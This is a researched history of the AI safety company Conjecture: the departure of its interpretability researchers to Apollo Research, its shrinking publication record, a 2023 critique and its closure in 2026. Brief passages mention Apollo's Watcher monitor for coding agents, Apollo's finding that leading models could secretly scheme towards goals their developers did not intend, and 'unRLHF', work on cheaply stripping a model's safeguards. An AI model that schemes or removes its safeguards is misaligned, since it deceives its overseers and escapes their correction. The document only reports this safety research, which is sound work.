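Apollo had considered this structure from the start, though it worried that pursuing profit could conflict with safety. It now reserves a seat on its three-person board for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its former advisers, was the first to hold the seat. Investors have paid for a separate product team, while philanthropy still funds the governance work and some of the research.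 Apollo has moved closer to the model Conjecture chose in 2022, of selling products and doing safety research in the same company.

Apollo's main product is Watcher, which monitors AI coding agents and can block dangerous actions. Its researchers study scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In 2024 they found that several leading models could do this when strongly pushed towards a goal (Apollo Research's *Scheming research*). Apollo now puts more effort into predicting whether future models will scheme than into testing current ones. It also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies while models are still in training. In November 2026, it reported on a pilot of this at OpenAI involving six evaluators over four months.

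## What the exits did to Conjecture's research capacity

Conjecture lost most of the people who had led its published work, and it almost stopped publishing technical research. It still employed about as many people as before the exits, and by its own account it kept building computing infrastructure and language models.

### Staff, research leaders and infrastructure

The anonymous *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* reports that Conjecture grew from eight people in March 2022 to at least 22 by the end of that year, and gives the same number for June 2023. In February 2024, Leahy described the company as "20 strong". The difference between 22 and 20 means little, because the figure of 22 came from LinkedIn, where people who have just left a company may still appear as employees.

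The loss of research leaders was much larger. By June 2023 janus, Lee Sharkey and Beren Millidge had left, and Adam Shimi's incubator had closed. Sid Black gave up his board seat that December. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour were the main people remaining who had shaped the company's early research. Leahy had two years of professional experience in machine learning and had helped to run EleutherAI. Alfour had headed Marigold, a firm of more than 30 people that worked on the Tezos cryptocurrency.

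The critics thought the three founders had little experience of building a research organisation, though they considered Alfour's the most relevant. Neither Leahy nor Alfour had led the interpretability work, so the exits left it without a leader. By contrast, Leahy and Alfour had introduced the Cognitive Emulation (CoEm) plan themselves, and it needed engineers at least as much as interpretability researchers.

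The infohazard policy probably made some of the people who left harder to replace, since colleagues could not easily take over a secret project they knew little about. This was less of a problem for the interpretability research, because Conjecture had published its main results.

Leahy wrote that the company had built "state of the art language models" and had run supercomputers, breaking some of them. Conjecture's *Our Story* describes a team of researchers and engineers building a suite of language models and CoEm systems on top of them. Both accounts suggest that Conjecture could still do demanding technical work, but neither gives the models' sizes or any test results, so it is hard to judge how good the models were.

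### What Conjecture published

*Latest Articles*, Conjecture's list of its own posts and papers, has 23 items from April to December 2022, nine from January and February 2023, and six from the rest of 2023. It dates two more to February 2024, and the only other item from that year is a roadmap from December.

The company dates a discussion between Alfour and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, to 24 February 2024. That date is probably wrong, because LessWrong's index of posts about Conjecture places the discussion just before the CoEm announcement of 25 February 2023. The table therefore counts it in early 2023, which raises that period's total to ten and lowers the 2024 total to two.

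| Subject | Apr–Dec 2022 | Jan–Feb 2023 | Mar–Dec 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other research on AI systems | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Alignment concepts and research methods | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strategy and policy | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Company news and plans | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **23** | **10** | **6** | **2** |

The list has no bylines, but the people who left clearly wrote much of the early research. Their work includes the polytope paper, the sparse autoencoder report and an untitled September 2022 entry that appears to be "Simulators". LessWrong's index also links Millidge to a February 2023 post on how the internals of language models change during training.

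Only one of the eight items after February 2023, "Input Swap Graphs" (May 2023), looks like technical research by Conjecture's own staff. It is about a way to find out what the parts of a neural network do. A researcher gives some parts the values they would have had on a different input and lets the rest of the network run normally. If the output stays the same, those parts probably process the two inputs alike in the ways that affect the output.

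Another technical item, "unRLHF", is about removing a language model's safeguards cheaply. It came from the MATS training programme, with support from the non-profit Palisade Research. Conjecture was then the fiscal sponsor of MATS's London cohort, which may be why the company listed "unRLHF".

The other items from 2023 are a survey of employees' views on human extinction, advice for the British government's new AI taskforce, a proposal for an international institution with the sole right to develop advanced AI, and "Levels of Pluralism", an essay on how many competing approaches a science should pursue. The essay closely resembles the epistemology team's posts from July 2022, so its July 2023 date may be another mistake.

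Conjecture's list omits Sharkey's note on bilinear layers, as well as posts about a conference in Japan and an offer to hold public debates, all of which are in LessWrong's index. Adding them would bring the number of technical items by people at Conjecture after February 2023 to two, including Sharkey's, which he published shortly before he left.

### Whether the exits ended its public research

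It is at least partly true that the people who left Conjecture had led its most valued work, that the company did not replace them, and that it then published much less. But together these claims do not establish that the exits ended Conjecture's public alignment research.

Other safety researchers admired "Simulators" and built on the sparse autoencoder report, but Conjecture's leaders made clear in their November 2022 retrospective that they valued the early work much less. They may therefore have seen the exits as the loss of good researchers but not of essential projects.

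The evidence on whether Conjecture replaced the people who left is weaker. No new lead author of interpretability research emerged at the company, but a company giving up a line of research has no reason to hire someone to lead it. Conjecture may have hired people to lead parts of CoEm, and their work would have been mostly secret.

Conjecture's output fell, but the timing fits the change of agenda better than the exits. It published about five items a month in January and February 2023, compared with fewer than three a month in 2022, then listed nothing for March or April. Millidge was still head of research in those months, and Sharkey seems to have left in about May. The drop therefore came straight after the CoEm announcement and probably before most of the interpretability researchers had left. But these researchers may already have been preparing to start Apollo, so the exits could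 have begun to reduce output before anyone formally left.

Leahy had also become sceptical of interpretability. In a talk at MIT in March 2023, he argued that it faced serious barriers as a route to safety and would probably be dangerous by default. Conjecture would probably have published less interpretability research even if Sharkey and his colleagues had stayed.

Secrecy is another possible explanation. Conjecture may have done a lot of unpublished research on CoEm, and Leahy wrote that the plan took another year of incremental work after early 2023. But the infohazard policy took effect in July 2022, and Conjecture published many of its technical posts after that. The policy can explain the later silence only together with the new agenda, whose details Conjecture thought too risky to share.

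The growth of product work also left fewer people for research. The critics estimated that about 15 people remained for everything else, including policy and administration.

Conjecture probably published less research mainly because it had changed its agenda. The exits made that change hard to reverse, because the people who knew the interpretability work best had left.

### The critique of June 2023

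The anonymous critics thought Conjecture had little research capacity to lose. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, they judged most of its public research to be worse than the average machine learning conference paper. They thought several of its short updates combined would at best meet the lower standard of a workshop paper. They complained of unclear hypotheses, weak evidence that seemed cherry-picked, and a lack of peer-reviewed publications. They also found many of the posts hard to understand, although Conjecture's leaders thought they had spent too much effort on polish.

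The critics compared Conjecture with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The two had similar funding, and Redwood had also hired mostly people without machine learning research experience. The critics considered two of Redwood's papers more original and more rigorous than "Simulators" or the polytope paper. Comparing Conjecture with Redwood is fairer than comparing it with a large AI company, but the result still depends on the critics' opinion of the papers.

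They also thought Conjecture had hired too quickly. They argued that a research group should find a promising agenda before it grows, just as a new company normally stays small until it finds a product people want. A larger staff takes more managing, and people become attached to their projects, which makes it harder to change direction. They recommended that Conjecture stop hiring junior staff and consider becoming smaller, and they advised people not to work there.

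The critics' choice of examples weakens their verdict on the research. They examined "Simulators", the polytope paper and the infohazard policy in detail because Conjecture's leaders had been excited about them in the third quarter of 2022. The sparse autoencoder report came out that December, and the critics mentioned it without assessing it. Its importance was also much less obvious in June 2023 than it became a few months later.

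Conjecture's leaders replied, "We agree that our research output has been weak", and pointed out that they had already written about this publicly. But they objected that the critics were criticizing old strategies and had not engaged with the company's current direction. The critics answered that Conjecture had published too little about CoEm for anyone to assess it. They suggested that Conjecture show the details to a few trusted outside researchers if it could not publish them.

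Conjecture had criticised people in the effective altruism movement for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic. Its leaders suspected that this disagreement about strategy also motivated some of the attacks on its reputation. Conjecture's critics denied this and wrote that they shared some of the same concerns about those companies.

The commenter the critics addressed as Marius was Hobbhahn, Apollo's founder. The comment also appears on his user page, where he says he recently founded Apollo Research. He wrote that he had no stake in defending Conjecture and had never worked there. He was better informed than most outsiders, but the work he praised included the sparse autoencoder report, and he was not a disinterested judge of it because its three authors were now his colleagues.

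Hobbhahn mainly argued that Conjecture was doing "hits-based" research, in which most projects fail and a rare success justifies the rest. Such an organisation may have little to show for its first year, so he thought it fairer to judge it by how it worked. He thought Conjecture had responded sensibly to its slow start by running research sprints of about two weeks and publishing the results. He also thought its output was better than critics acknowledged. He wrote that "Simulators" had made a big difference to many people, and that the work on sparse coding and on the structure of language models' weights had led some independent researchers to change direction.

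Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, was not persuaded by the first argument, because anyone can claim to be doing hits-based research and a funder needs a reason to expect a hit from a particular team. The critics added that $10 million and a team of about 20 were a lot to support on speculation, and that Conjecture's failures had to count as well as its successes. Shah did persuade Hobbhahn that a public warning against working somewhere does not need stronger evidence than a public recommendation.

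How much Conjecture lost through the exits depends on which of these two ways of judging research is right. If the critics were right to judge it by its output up to June 2023, it lost people who had produced little of value. Hobbhahn judged research by its chance of a future hit. That chance depends heavily on who is doing the research, so on his view the exits greatly reduced Conjecture's research capacity. Later events support Hobbhahn on this point. The sparse autoencoder report proved to be a hit, or at least the start of one, and all three of its authors had left before this was clear.

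### Enterprise work and the end of the project

By February 2024, Conjecture was working with its first enterprise customers. Leahy called CoEm "the AI businesses actually want to buy", arguing that companies want systems that reliably carry out instructions. If he was right, the same system would serve both safety research and products, and the company no longer had to choose between them. Conjecture compared a language model to an aircraft engine, and its own systems to the rest of the aircraft, which lets people use the engine safely.

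In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap for "Cognitive Software", its new name for the CoEm approach, covering 2025 and beyond. The roadmap was still the newest article on its website in June 2026. Conjecture may have made progress in private, but it published no evidence there that CoEm systems had reached the reliability Leahy had described.

Conjecture may also have run short of money. Judging from its accounts, it had about £2.9 million in cash at the end of 2024. At that year's rate of decline, the cash would have lasted about seven months, so Conjecture must have found more income or investment, or cut its costs, to keep going through 2025.

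In March 2026, Leahy announced in a post called "Conjecture: A Retrospective" that the project was ending. He became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit he had previously advised, which works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

The exits probably did not cause the closure on their own, since the company continued for almost three years after the interpretability researchers left. But they did make the company more dependent on Leahy, its only remaining director. His move to ControlAI fitted his argument that alignment research would be irrelevant if nothing stopped reckless developers from building dangerous AI. He was already doing most of his work on that problem through ControlAI.
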